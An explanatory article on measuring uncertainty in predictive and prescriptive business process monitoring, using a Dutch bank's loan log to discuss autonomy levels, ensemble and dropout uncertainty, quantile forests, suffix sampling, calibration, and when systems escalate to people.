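# Uncertainty in AI-driven business processes, and when a system should act without a person

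## What does it mean for an AI system to act on its own in a business process?

A business process is a sequence of tasks that an organisation carries out to reach a goal, such as paying a supplier, settling an insurance claim or deciding on a loan. Business process management is the discipline of designing, running and improving these processes. Organisations have used machines in them for decades. In *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026) describe the progression from paper forms and checklists to workflow software, which tracks each piece of work and routes it to the next employee, and then to rule engines for routine decisions and software robots that imitate an employee's work on screen. For each of these software tools, someone had to specify in advance what it should do in each situation.

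Machine learning loosened that requirement. A model trained on records of past work can forecast how a piece of work in progress will end, and newer systems also act on the forecast. At every step, such a system can act, wait, or hand the decision to a person. The forecast alone is not enough to determine which of these is right, and much of the research on uncertainty in business processes studies how to make that choice.

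### A loan application and the words for its parts

Lending shows the problem well and has a large public record. A Dutch bank released its data for the Business Process Intelligence Challenge at the *13th International Workshop on Business Process Intelligence 2017*, a contest in which students, academics and professionals analysed one company's records. The data include 31,509 loan applications, 42,995 offers that the bank made on them, and 1,202,267 recorded steps, or about 38 per application. The archived copy, van Dongen's *BPI Challenge 2017* (2017), covers applications that customers filed online in 2016 and their progress until 1 February 2017. Researchers have tested their methods on these data ever since, which makes their results easier to compare but also means that a good part of the evidence in this field comes from one bank in one year.

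*Guided Interaction Exploration in Artifact-centric Process Models* (2017) describes how a Dutch lender handles such an application. The customer submits it, and the lender declines some applications immediately after a first check. When the remaining files are complete, the lender sends each customer an offer with concrete terms. Once the customer responds, the lender validates the application and accepts or declines it. The customer can cancel at any point. Employees also make phone calls during the process. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) reports 8,127 events at one large Dutch lender of a type whose name translates as "Calling after offers".

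In an invented example, a customer applies to a bank for a €15,000 loan to buy a car. The bank sent an offer ten days ago and has had no answer. It can call the customer, send a second offer on different terms, or do nothing.

This application, from submission to final decision, is one *case*. Each recorded step in it is an *event*. *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring* (2017) sets out the standard definitions, in which an event has the name of the activity, the time it happened and an identifier for its case. Some further data stay fixed for the whole case, such as the loan's amount and purpose. Others change from one event to the next, such as the employee who did the work. The events of all completed cases form the *event log*.

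A case also has an *outcome*. In *Prescriptive Process Monitoring Under Resource Constraints*, Shoush and Dumas (2021) count a loan case as a success if the customer accepts and signs the offer, and as a failure if the customer rejects it or the bank cancels the application. These labels reflect the bank's interests. A customer who rejects an expensive loan may well have chosen wisely, but the case still counts as a failure.

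While a case is still running, its outcome is unknown and the log holds only its first events, called the *prefix*. Here the prefix is submission, check, offer. The ten days of silence are not an event and show up only as a gap between the last timestamp and the present. A model in use has only prefixes to work with, so Shoush and Dumas train it on prefixes too. They cut each completed case into its first event, its first two events, its first three and so on, and label each prefix with the case's final outcome. They then turn each prefix into a row of numbers containing the fixed data of the case, a count of how often each activity has occurred so far, and some facts about timing. From many thousands of these rows, the model learns to estimate the probability of failure.

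### From a prediction to a phone call

*Predictive process monitoring* produces that probability. For the car loan, it might give an 80% chance that the customer will not sign. An employee can read the figure and decide what, if anything, to do about it.

The next step is a recommendation. *Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (2021) defines the field of that name as a family of methods that recommend interventions during a case to improve one or more measures of performance. An *intervention* is an action in a running case meant to improve its outcome. For the car loan, the system might recommend the call. Researchers have to choose which recorded activity to treat as the intervention. Shoush and Dumas chose an alternative loan offer, and *When to intervene?* (2022) likewise uses a second offer to customers who had received only one. The bank itself had not settled whether second offers help.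 In 2017 it asked the contestants, among other things, how acceptance compares between applicants with one offer and applicants with several.

*Prescriptive Process Monitoring* notes that a recommendation brings its full benefit only if the intervention is effective and somebody follows the advice. A system that acts on its own meets the second condition, because if it calls the customer itself, no busy loan officer can overlook the advice. It also eases a practical limit, since Shoush and Dumas built their method around the limited hours an officer has for preparing offers. Acting alone doesn't make the intervention more effective, though, and it removes a safeguard. An employee might remember that this customer rang last week to say she had bought the car from her savings, but the system can't take that call into account if it was never logged.

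*AUTOBIZ*, a report by De Giacomo, Dumas and colleagues on a research seminar held in May 2025, also treats a business process as autonomous once the system acts instead of only recommending. Prescriptive systems recommend interventions that somebody has defined beforehand. Autonomous systems also trigger interventions, including responses to changes that nobody foresaw, within limits that people have set. The field calls such a set of limits a *frame*.

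A system can act without a person and still not be autonomous. A phone robot that calls every customer after ten days of silence needs no employee, but it makes no choices. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) calls this automation, the execution of predefined tasks exactly as specified, and reserves "autonomy" for software that chooses how to act in light of its goals. *From Automation to Autonomisation* (Bandara, Leyer and Rosemann, 2025) uses "autonomisation" for much the same shift, in which organisations let systems decide how a process should run.

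The distinction matters because it changes where misjudgements can occur. The author of the phone robot's rule made one judgement for all customers. An autonomous system judges each case separately, using a prediction that may be good on average but poor for a particular customer. Many designs fall in between. A system that calls whenever the predicted chance of failure exceeds 70% follows a fixed rule, but it applies that rule to a learned estimate, so errors in the estimate can lead it to make the wrong decision.

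### Four levels of autonomy

One of the seminar's working groups, six researchers with Estefania Serral as first author, proposed a four-level scale for how far a system acts on its own. They modelled it on the standard the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles. They thought an older scale, Sheridan's levels of automation, fit less well because it deals with isolated tasks rather than a whole process. The last column of the table applies their definitions to the loan.

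| Level | What the system does | The unanswered loan offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Nothing; people carry out and coordinate every task | An employee notices the silence, decides to call and calls |
| 1: Process assistance | Gives recommendations or flags anomalies to employees | The system flags the case and suggests a call; an employee decides |
| 2: Partial autonomy | Carries out isolated tasks within predefined boundaries, without adapting to context | The system rings every customer who has been silent for ten days |
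| 3: Contextual autonomy | Performs most tasks and steers the flow of work according to context; people step in only in exceptional cases | The system picks the call, the second offer or neither for each customer, and carries it out |

Much of Level 2 would count as automation in the sense Calvanese and colleagues use, whatever the level is called. Autonomy in their sense begins at Level 3, which the working group described as a target.

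The group judged in May 2025 that most current systems were at Level 1 or 2. Its members know the field, with five at universities and one at Meta, but they cited no survey or count of deployed systems. The judgement may also be out of date, because what companies deploy changes quickly.

Giving a whole system a single autonomy level can also mislead. The group applied its levels separately to tasks, to the flow of work between tasks and to the process as a whole. A bank could let software choose who makes the follow-up call (a task) and which applications skip a step (the flow), but let only its managers change the lending process itself. The group also aims for systems that rewrite their own process.

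The more serious difficulty is that people step in "only in exceptional cases" at Level 3, but the definition does not say what makes a case exceptional. The unanswered offer looks ordinary, yet the system may still need to leave it alone because the model has little data on customers like this one. The group did require a Level 3 system to communicate its decisions, reasons and uncertainty to the people involved. But the level only describes how much a system may do in general, so whether it should act in a particular case has to be decided some other way.

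### Where the question comes from

*AI-Augmented Business Process Management Systems* (2022), a research manifesto by Dumas, Fournier and colleagues, developed the idea of AI software that runs a whole process within set limits. The system repeatedly takes in data about the process, reasons about what to do, acts, and observes the effects. In the paper's example, the cooling fails in a truck full of perishable goods. The system finds a service station, sends the truck there, and works out whether the truck can be repaired in time or a replacement must be sent.

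The paper describes an ideal system that is "adjustably autonomous" and can recognise where it lacks information and ask for it. The system should also escalate key decisions about individual cases, with enough context for a person to decide well, and people could always override it. As a simple example of where to set the boundary, the system may accept temperature deviations of up to 10% and has to notify a person about anything larger. This rule is easy to check and audit, but it sets a limit on the cargo's temperature and doesn't indicate how far anyone should trust the system's judgement about the cargo. A deviation of 3% from a faulty sensor could deserve more human attention than one of 12% with an obvious cause.

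The seminar came closer to that second quantity. It brought together researchers in AI and process management from 4 to 9 May 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science research meetings. Serral's working group, whose brief included uncertainty, said a central question was when a system should refrain from automation and return control to people, especially in ambiguous or high-risk situations. The group linked the answer to measurement, because a system that can quantify its uncertainty has a basis for deciding when to escalate.

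The second manifesto, by Calvanese and colleagues, grew out of the seminar and appeared in 2026. Seven of its eighteen authors had also signed the first. It replaces the single system of 2022 with a collection of agents, some human and some software, each of which perceives, reasons and acts in pursuit of goals. Calvanese and colleagues ask almost the same question as the seminar did: when should an agent give up its autonomy and return control to a person, for instance because it has too little confidence and may be about to make a mistake? They explain that agents make this question harder because language models and similar techniques contain an element of chance, the surroundings of a process vary and drift, and people do things that are difficult to anticipate.

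Both manifestos set out a vision, but neither is evidence that it works. Calvanese and colleagues call for empirical research to confirm or challenge their assumptions. The group of people behind this work is also fairly small. Marlon Dumas of the University of Tartu signed both manifestos, helped to organise the seminar and co-wrote several of the other works on which this field draws. Agreement among these documents therefore lends the vision some support, but less than the number of signatures suggests.

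### Act, wait or escalate

The 80% for the customer who has not answered looks like a reason to act, but a second application could have the same figure based on far fewer similar cases. For the first application, the model has learned from thousands of similar car loans. The second might be for a loan with an unusual purpose, with perhaps a dozen like it in the log. An employee who knew this would not rely on the two figures equally.

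Suppose both figures are sound. The first customer may have signed with another bank, in which case a call wastes a few minutes and a second offer changes nothing. The other may have misread the monthly cost, which a call would clear up. Both cases are likely to end without a signature, but only the other customer is worth calling. The probability of failure cannot be used to tell the two apart, because it is a forecast of how a case will end, not of what a call would change. The possible mistakes also differ in seriousness. An unnecessary call is a small annoyance, whereas an unnecessary second offer on better terms gives money away to somebody who would have signed the first offer.

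The choice also depends on timing. The customer may reply tomorrow, which would make the prefix one event longer. Andreas Metzger of the University of Duisburg-Essen said in a talk at the seminar that earlier predictions leave more time to change course but are often less reliable. Waiting is therefore also a decision, and it may be the right one even though it leaves less time to act.

The *gate* is the rule that determines whether the system acts by itself or escalates, handing the decision to a person. A simple gate might use only a threshold on the predicted probability. The seminar's working group wanted the gate to use more information, particularly the kind of uncertainty involved. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, as when customers with identical files do different things. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. According to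 the group, gathering more data before acting may help with epistemic uncertainty, but more data of the same kind will not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so the system should hedge instead. The group left open how a system could tell the two apart while a case is running.

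## What kinds of uncertainty arise, and how are they measured?

Suppose a model gives the car loan a 70% chance of ending without a signature. That figure can mislead the bank in several ways. The log may be wrong because an employee phoned the customer on Tuesday but never entered the call. The outcome may depend on something that isn't in any file, such as whether her brother offers to lend her the money. Or the bank may have made so few loans of this kind that the model had little data to learn from.

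Each kind of uncertainty has a different remedy. Bad records need to be fixed, preferably in the system that produces them. If the outcome depends on chance, the bank could hedge by making a cheap phone call instead of a costly second offer, or wait until the customer does something informative. If the model lacks examples, the bank can collect more or escalate the case to an employee who knows such loans. Waiting helps little in that situation, because a week adds an event or two to this case but hardly any similar cases to the log.

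### Errors and gaps in the event log

*Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst, 2020) describes problems with event logs, the records analysed in process mining. Some entries are false because a system failed or an employee mistyped. Others are too coarse. If a system stores only the date of each event, nobody can recover the order of two events on the same day. Others are ambiguous, as when the only record of a step is a photograph or a free-text note that someone has to interpret.

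Events in process logs often share a timestamp. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Business Process Executions with Neural Temporal Point Processes* (Yuan, Grigori and van der Aa, 2026) studied ten public logs and found that up to 46% of consecutive events had the same timestamp. Not all of these are errors. Some come from coarse clocks, and a better clock helps only with these. Others come from employees who process files in batches or from steps that run in parallel. *Probabilistic and Non-Deterministic Event Data in Process Mining* (2022) makes the same distinction between information lost during recording and uncertainty that belongs to the process itself.

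When a log doesn't record the order of events, the effect on a prediction depends on how the model reads the prefix. Suppose the bank sent the offer and phoned the customer on the same day, and the log doesn't show which came first. The activity counts that Shoush and Dumas fed to their model are the same either way, but a neural network that reads the events in sequence may give a different probability for each order. The bank could run the network on both orders and measure the difference between the probabilities. Pegoraro and colleagues do something similar for conformance checking, which compares a case with the rules of the process. They calculate the best and worst scores that any possible version of the case could get.

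They also distinguish two ways of recording uncertainty. Under "strong" uncertainty, the log lists the possible values of an entry without probabilities. Under "weak" uncertainty, it also gives their probabilities, such as 0.7 for a phone call and 0.3 for an email. The log can also mark an event as one that may never have happened. The bank could weight the prediction for each version by its probability if the uncertainty is weak, but can only report the range of predictions if it is strong.

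According to *Conformance Checking Over Stochastically Known Logs* (2022), analysts usually filter out cases with uncertain data or repair the values before the analysis starts. *Mining Uncertain Event Data in Process Mining* (Pegoraro and van der Aalst, 2019) describes how filtering and repair tools find the errors. Many learn which sequences of events are frequent in the log and treat infrequent ones as noise.

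That shortcut is risky for a system that must later estimate its own uncertainty, because rare records aren't always wrong. A bank that cleans its log this way could delete the dozen genuine loans with an unusual purpose, leaving the model with even less data on them. The cleaning could also remove real variation in how customers behave, which would make the process look more predictable than it is. Better recording avoids the problem, but Pegoraro and colleagues point out that it isn't always possible. Some jurisdictions require paper documents, and software that records everything employees do raises ethical objections.

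### Chance in the process and gaps in the model

Even a perfect log leaves the other two sources of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, assume that each file has a true probability of a given outcome. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain if a model had that exact probability. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having only an estimate of it and not knowing how far off the estimate is.

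The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the bank records. Wimmer and colleagues count inputs that are insufficient to explain the outcome among the sources of aleatoric uncertainty. Textbooks call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, but in a business process, asking the customer can often reduce it. For example, if the bank has no record that a customer has already bought the car from her savings, her outcome appears random given the model's inputs, but one phone call would resolve the uncertainty.

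Epistemic uncertainty also has more than one cause. In *An Uncertainty-Aware ED-LSTM for Probabilistic Suffix Prediction*, Mustroph, Kunkler and Rinderle-Ma (2025) distinguish between having too little data and using a model that is too simple to represent the process. Collecting more cases fixes only the first problem. Wimmer and colleagues note that the second is hard to treat formally and that researchers often leave it out. Most of the measures below also leave it out.

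### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task but differ slightly, for example because each started training from different random numbers. For a given prefix, each model gives a probability. Close agreement between these probabilities suggests that the data were enough to determine the answer, while wide differences mean that the data were compatible with several answers.

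The standard way to put numbers on this uses entropy, a measure from information theory. For an outcome that happens with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

It is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0.5. The calculation then goes as follows:

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' average prediction.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the members' own entropies.
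- Epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part.

The last quantity, also called mutual information, is how much learning which member was right would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, on average.

Take two loans and an ensemble of three models. The table shows the probability that each customer will not sign.

| Members' predictions | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
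|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.432 | 0.450 |

For the second loan, the three models' entropies are 0.286, 0.286 and 0.722. Their average is 0.432, which leaves 0.450 of the total (figures are rounded). The two loans have the same average prediction and the same total entropy, but the individual predictions differ. For the first loan, all three models predict that such customers fail to sign seven times in ten. For the second, two models predict almost certain failure while the third gives a fairly good chance of success, so an employee should probably look at the file.

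The total cannot show this, because it depends only on the average. *When to intervene?* sets out the full decomposition but filters loan cases by their total uncertainty. It keeps cases with an average above 0.5 and, in its main results, a total below 0.75. By its own formula, with the total measured in bits, these are exactly the cases with an average above about 0.79. The uncertainty filter was therefore equivalent to a stricter probability threshold and did not use the split into two parts.

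### Objections to the split

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the decomposition but dispute the usual interpretation of its parts. They list properties that a sensible measure should have and show that the entropy-based measures lack several of them.

Two models can have the same total uncertainty even though they represent different states of knowledge. Suppose one model treats every probability of success between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, while another treats the outcome as already settled, with a 50% chance that failure is certain and a 50% chance that success is certain. Both have an average probability of 0.5 and a total uncertainty of 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues find this odd because the second model represents a good deal of knowledge, though they concede that one could argue the uncertainty about the outcome itself is the same. That seems right for a bank that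 has to decide today, since it faces even odds in both cases, but the difference matters if the bank could first find out more.

They also object that the epistemic part is too small in the first situation. They argue that complete ignorance should get the highest possible value, but it gets only about 0.28 bits, against a full bit for the model with two extreme possibilities. Another property on their list weakens this objection: epistemic uncertainty should rise when the plausible probabilities spread further apart around the same average. Moving from the even distribution to the two extremes spreads them in this way, so the strict form of this property requires the extremes to score higher, and no measure could satisfy both demands.

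A third problem is that the same gap between predictions produces more epistemic uncertainty near certainty, so a fixed limit on the epistemic part would be much stricter there. Two members that predict 0.4 and 0.6 have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.029 bits, while two that predict 0.8 and 1.0 have 0.108 bits. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) responds to such criticism by replacing entropy with variance. The total becomes p(1 − p) for the average prediction, the aleatoric part is the average of the members' own p(1 − p), and the epistemic part is the variance of their predictions. Both pairs then have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.01. For the loans in the table, the total is 0.21 in both cases, and the epistemic part is 0 for the first and 0.125 for the second, so the second loan is more doubtful under both methods.

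Wimmer and colleagues show that the aleatoric figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance in the process as long as epistemic uncertainty is present. This objection matters more to a gate, and switching to variance doesn't resolve it. In the second loan, the aleatoric figure was 0.432 bits, an average over the three models. If the two models at 0.95 are right, the true value is 0.286 bits, and if the third is right, it is 0.722. The average matches neither value, and it isn't an upper or lower limit on the true one. A system should therefore be slow to attribute the uncertainty to chance and hedge unless the epistemic part is small.

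Another weakness is that ensembles are small. Deep neural networks take so much computation to train that, according to Wimmer and colleagues, ensembles of them usually have five to ten members, which is a coarse sample of all the models that would fit the data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) adds that mutual information makes sense only if one treats the model's parameters as random. The few trained networks have to approximate the distribution of those parameters.

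Despite these objections, a 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, lists refinements for small ensembles and still calls the method standard for choosing which examples to label next, answering only when a prediction is reliable, and spotting unfamiliar inputs. All three uses mainly need the scores to rank cases correctly, so the objections about absolute values matter less there. But the ranking may be unreliable too. *An Isotropic Approach* cites a 2025 result by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators fall to nearly random performance once the data contain a non-trivial amount of aleatoric uncertainty. Data on loan customers are noisy, so if that result carries over to event logs, the epistemic score would fail where a bank needs it.

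### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble of ten neural networks takes ten times the computation of one, both to train and to make each prediction. Decision trees need less. *When to intervene?* used CatBoost, software that builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The researchers trained the model repeatedly from different random seeds on the Dutch loan log of 2017, with a stated ensemble size of 50. They measured the gain from interventions, which doesn't test whether a high uncertainty score goes with more errors.

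Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's connections during training, which keeps its output from depending too heavily on any of them. It is normally turned off for predictions, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same prefix through the network many times. Each run switches off different connections and gives a slightly different answer, and the spread of the answers is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

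That covers only one of the two kinds. In 2021 Hans Weytjens and Jochen De Weerdt brought dropout to the prediction of remaining time, and their approach combines it with a learned noise term. The network gets a second output. Besides the expected number of days, it gives a standard deviation σ for this particular case. No log contains the true σ, so the network has to learn it through its training penalty, which for each example is

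½ [(error / σ)² + log σ²].

Suppose a prediction is off by 10 days. With σ = 2, the penalty is 13.2, because σ is much smaller than the error. With σ = 50, it is 3.9, because the second term grows with σ. The penalty is lowest, at 2.8, when σ equals the size of the error. Over many examples, the network learns to predict a large σ for the kinds of cases where its errors tend to be large.

The total variance is the sum of the variances of the two parts. If the runs differ by a standard deviation of 6 days and the learned noise has a standard deviation of 8 days, the combined standard deviation is √(36 + 64) = 10 days, not the 14 days obtained by adding the standard deviations. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), an engineering review, warns that adding separately estimated epistemic and aleatoric bounds does not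 in general give a predictive distribution that matches actual outcomes.

Mustroph and colleagues call dropout simple and efficient, which is true compared with training many networks. *When to intervene?* describes it as computationally demanding, which is also true for a system that has to run each prefix hundreds of times while cases are in progress. Mustroph and colleagues summarise the work by Weytjens and De Weerdt, and a later comparison of dropout and ensembles for predicting the next activity, as showing how uncertainty and accuracy correlate. Such a correlation is useful for sorting cases, but it doesn't guarantee that an estimated uncertainty of 10 days matches the size of the actual errors.

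### Quantile regression forests

Another approach measures uncertainty by how much past outcomes varied, rather than by how much models disagree. A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree puts a new case through a series of tests, such as whether the amount is above €10,000 or whether the customer has already had a call, until the case reaches a leaf, a small group of similar past cases. An ordinary forest averages the outcomes in those leaves, while a quantile regression forest keeps the individual outcomes, so it can show how much they vary.

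If the new case falls in a leaf with 20 past cases, that tree gives each of them a weight of 1/20 and gives all other cases zero. Averaging the weights over all the trees shows how relevant each past case is to the new one. The system then sorts the past outcomes and finds the values below which 5% and 95% of the weight lies, which are the ends of a 90% interval. The same forest can produce every such interval without retraining.

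*Quantifying and Explaining Machine Learning Uncertainty in Predictive Process Monitoring* (Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke, 2023) applies this at a medium-sized German manufacturer of vessel components, where planners had been estimating the duration of each production step by intuition. The company's log held 12,077 orders with 55,846 steps of 30 kinds, including plasma welding and edge deburring. The researchers trained a forest of 100 decision trees on the oldest 85% of the orders and tested it on the newest 7.5%.

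Overall, the 90% intervals came close to their target, containing the true duration for 89.5% of the 3,608 test steps. They were also wide, averaging 155 minutes, while the average test step took 93 minutes. A planner given such an interval would learn that a job might take anywhere from half an hour to about three hours. This width may well reflect real variation in the process.

The company's experts wanted predictions sorted into low, medium and high uncertainty, so Mehdiyev and colleagues divided each interval's width by the predicted duration and set the group boundaries on a separate part of the data. In the test data, the intervals contained the true duration for 92.2% of the steps in the high group, 90.7% in the medium group and 85.3% in the low group. For one of the dishing presses, the figure in the low group was 72.4%. The intervals were therefore least reliable in the low group,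 whose predictions a company would automate first.

A likely reason is selection. Sorting by width groups intervals that are narrow because the work is predictable with those that are narrow because the past jobs the forest used happened to have similar durations. Dividing by the predicted duration may make this worse, since a prediction that is much too high shrinks the relative width. That would fit the finding that when an interval missed, the step had finished faster than the lower limit in about 65% of cases. These results come from one company's log, but the same problem could arise elsewhere, so it makes sense to check the low group separately whenever predictions are sorted this way.

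Mehdiyev and colleagues also examined what makes an interval wide. They used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, but applied it to the interval's width instead of the prediction. The quantity ordered had the largest effect on width across the test data. For one pressing job, the sheet width narrowed the interval by 70 minutes and an unusual bend radius widened it by 47. Planners can use this to see which orders to question. But when a large order has a wide interval, the analysis can't show whether the durations of large orders really vary or the log contains few of them, because the forest's output is the same in both cases.

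### Sampling the rest of a case

Each method so far predicts one number. For the loan, a bank might also want to know whether the customer will send back incomplete documents, how many calls will follow, and when the case will close. The remaining steps in a case form its *suffix*. Most earlier methods predict only the most likely suffix, but in a varied process even that one can be quite improbable.

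Mustroph and colleagues sample many possible continuations of a case. Their model is built from LSTMs, neural networks that read events one at a time and keep a memory of earlier ones. One part condenses the prefix, the events so far. A second part predicts the next event, giving probabilities for the activity and a mean and standard deviation for the time. The system draws an event from these, feeds it back in, and repeats until it draws the end of the case or reaches a length limit. The researchers ran this process 1,000 times for each prefix, with dropout on throughout.

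The output is a thousand possible futures, which a bank can use to estimate almost anything about how the loan will proceed. If 640 of them contain a request for missing documents, the estimated probability of that request is 64%. The drawback is computing time, since one forecast for a loan with 20 events still to come takes about 20,000 steps of the network.

They tested it on four real logs, including the 2017 loan log, and one artificial log. The table gives the average error in remaining time for the model setting they judged best, and compares the true times with the sampled ones.

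| Log | Error of the most likely suffix | Error of the average sample | True times against the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets, Italian software company | 11.76 days | 9.58 days | Samples spread too widely |
| Hospital patients with sepsis | 34.50 days | 31.18 days | Often longer than the largest samples |
| Loan applications, 2017 | 10.73 days | 10.62 days | Often longer than the largest samples |
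| Laboratory virus tests | 170.87 seconds | 170.44 seconds | Often at the very low end |
| Repair shop (artificial) | 0.73 days | 0.78 days | Often in the lower part |

For the loans, sampling barely improves the prediction of remaining time. It improves the prediction of suffix length more. The most likely suffix was off by 41 events on average, which is more than the length of an average case, while the samples were off by 11. Sampling did worse at predicting the exact activities in the laboratory log, where a workflow engine runs the tests and most cases follow one path. This is expected, because drawing a thousand samples is useful only when a case can continue in different ways.

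The last column matters more for a gate. To fill it, Mustroph and colleagues calculated, for each case, what share of the 1,000 samples fell at or below the true remaining time. If the spread is right, these shares are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. They visibly depart from an even distribution in every log, although the abstract describes the model as well calibrated. For the loans, the shares cluster at 1, which means that cases often took longer than nearly all of the samples predicted. A bank that used these forecasts to promise completion dates would miss them more often than it expected.

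In another setting, the researchers used a log-normal distribution, because durations can't be negative and this distribution allows only positive values. It also has a long upper tail, so a few extreme draws dominated the average. The error rose to 1,387 days for the loans and roughly 177 days for the laboratory tests, which take about five and a half hours. The same setting gave the best result on the artificial log, because that log's timestamps were drawn from a log-normal distribution. The researchers plan to cap the variance.

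In 2026, Yuan and colleagues approached the same problem with a temporal point process, a model that mainly predicts when each event will happen. Standard versions assume that two events never happen at exactly the same moment, so they give zero probability to simultaneous events, which are common in real logs. The new model first estimates the probability that the next event follows with no gap. If there is a gap, the model describes its length as a mixture of several log-normal curves, so that fast automatic steps and slow human ones can have separate curves. On ten public logs, which don't include the 2017 loans, Yuan and colleagues report that their model gave the best-calibrated remaining-time predictions of the methods they compared and produced predictions the fastest.

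The speed comes from predicting the next event in a single pass, but estimating the distribution of the remaining time still requires sampling. When the model samples the rest of a case, it is given the true number of events still to come, because it has no marker for the end of a case. Nobody at the bank knows on day ten how many steps an application has left. The comparison may still be fair if every method had the same help, but a live system would have an extra source of error that the test removed. The model also has a single set of trained weights, so the spread of its predictions reflects chance in the process, with no separate estimate of what the model hasn't learned.

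### Cases unlike any in the log

The loan with an unusual purpose is the case that epistemic uncertainty is supposed to catch. Here the evidence from business processes is thinnest.

When an input is far from the training data, the members of an ensemble should give diverse predictions, which should raise the uncertainty score. *When to intervene?* argues for ensembles over dropout partly because a 2021 review found dropout unreliable on such inputs. But diverse predictions aren't guaranteed, because the members all learned from the same columns of the same log. For example, a decision tree that last splits on "amount above €75,000" puts loans of €80,000 and €800,000 in the same leaf. If every tree in every member does this, the members will give similar predictions for the larger loan, and the measured epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero.

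Quantile forests have the same gap, because every new case lands in some leaf, however little it resembles the training cases there, and gets an interval as narrow as theirs. A learned noise term has the same problem, because the network learned σ from familiar cases and can only extrapolate to others. The model by Mustroph and colleagues has a special category for values that never occurred in training, such as a new loan purpose, but the training data contain no examples of that category, so the network could not learn what it should imply.

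Data preparation hides the problem further. Yuan and colleagues drop the longest 5% of cases, and *When to intervene?* cuts off prefixes beyond the 90th percentile of length. Both steps have good technical reasons, but they remove some of the strangest cases before testing.

A bank can easily test the epistemic score by removing all loans for one purpose from the training data, retraining the ensemble, and checking whether the score rises when it is given those loans. Neither *When to intervene?* nor Mustroph and colleagues include such a test. Until a system has passed one, it is prudent to show next to the score how many completed cases share the current case's purpose, rough size and stage. This count is crude, and somebody has to decide which cases are similar. But if there are only twelve, agreement among fifty models trained on those twelve cases is a weak reason to act without a person.

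## When can a stated confidence be trusted?

The number of similar past cases shows how much evidence a probability is based on, but not whether the probability is right. To check that, a bank has to compare predictions with outcomes. If a model gave 500 past applications an 80% chance of ending without a signature, about 400 of them should have ended that way. Researchers call this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies *calibration*.

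*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) illustrates the check with a weather forecast. Over a year, the forecaster gives a 70–80% chance of rain on 50 days. Rain on 38 of them would be about right, but rain on only 20 would be a reason to distrust the forecasts. Fifty days can expose only large errors, though. If the true rate were 75%, anything from about 32 to 43 rainy days would be unremarkable, and if it were 65%, the count would still fall in that range more often than not.

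### Calibration and resolution

A common summary of the mismatch is the *expected calibration error*. An analyst sorts the cases into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction p̄ₖ in each bin with the share of its cases that had the outcome, ȳₖ. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases nₖ in each bin out of N in total:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) |p̄ₖ − ȳₖ|.

The *Brier score* measures more than calibration. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. When all cases in a group have the same prediction pₖ, and ȳ is the outcome's overall rate, the score equals reliability − resolution + base-rate uncertainty:

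- Reliability is Σ (nₖ / N)(pₖ − ȳₖ)², the penalty for miscalibration.
- Resolution is Σ (nₖ / N)(ȳₖ − ȳ)², which grows as the model separates cases with different outcomes.
- Base-rate uncertainty is ȳ(1 − ȳ), which depends on the process and not on the model.

Three invented models assess the same 1,000 loan applications, 400 of which end without a signature. The base-rate uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Two of the models split the applications into the same halves, one with 350 unsigned loans and the other with 50.

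| Predicted chance of no signature | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for every application | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 70% for one half, 10% for the other | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 90% for one half, 10% for the other | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The model that always gives the base rate of 40% is perfectly calibrated but useless for a gate, because any threshold would automate every application or none. The overconfident model has the worst calibration error, but it still separates risky applications from safe ones, and the bank can correct it by reading every 90% as 70%. No such correction would help the constant model, because it gives every application the same figure. A bank that chose between these models on calibration error alone could therefore pick the constant one.

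### Repairing the probabilities

Miscalibration does the most damage when a rule compares a model's predicted probability with a fixed threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring in Healthcare* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that calls in a specialist when a patient's predicted risk of needing intensive care exceeds 30%. If a patient's true risk is 40% but the model predicts 25%, nobody calls the specialist, even if the model ranks patients well by risk.

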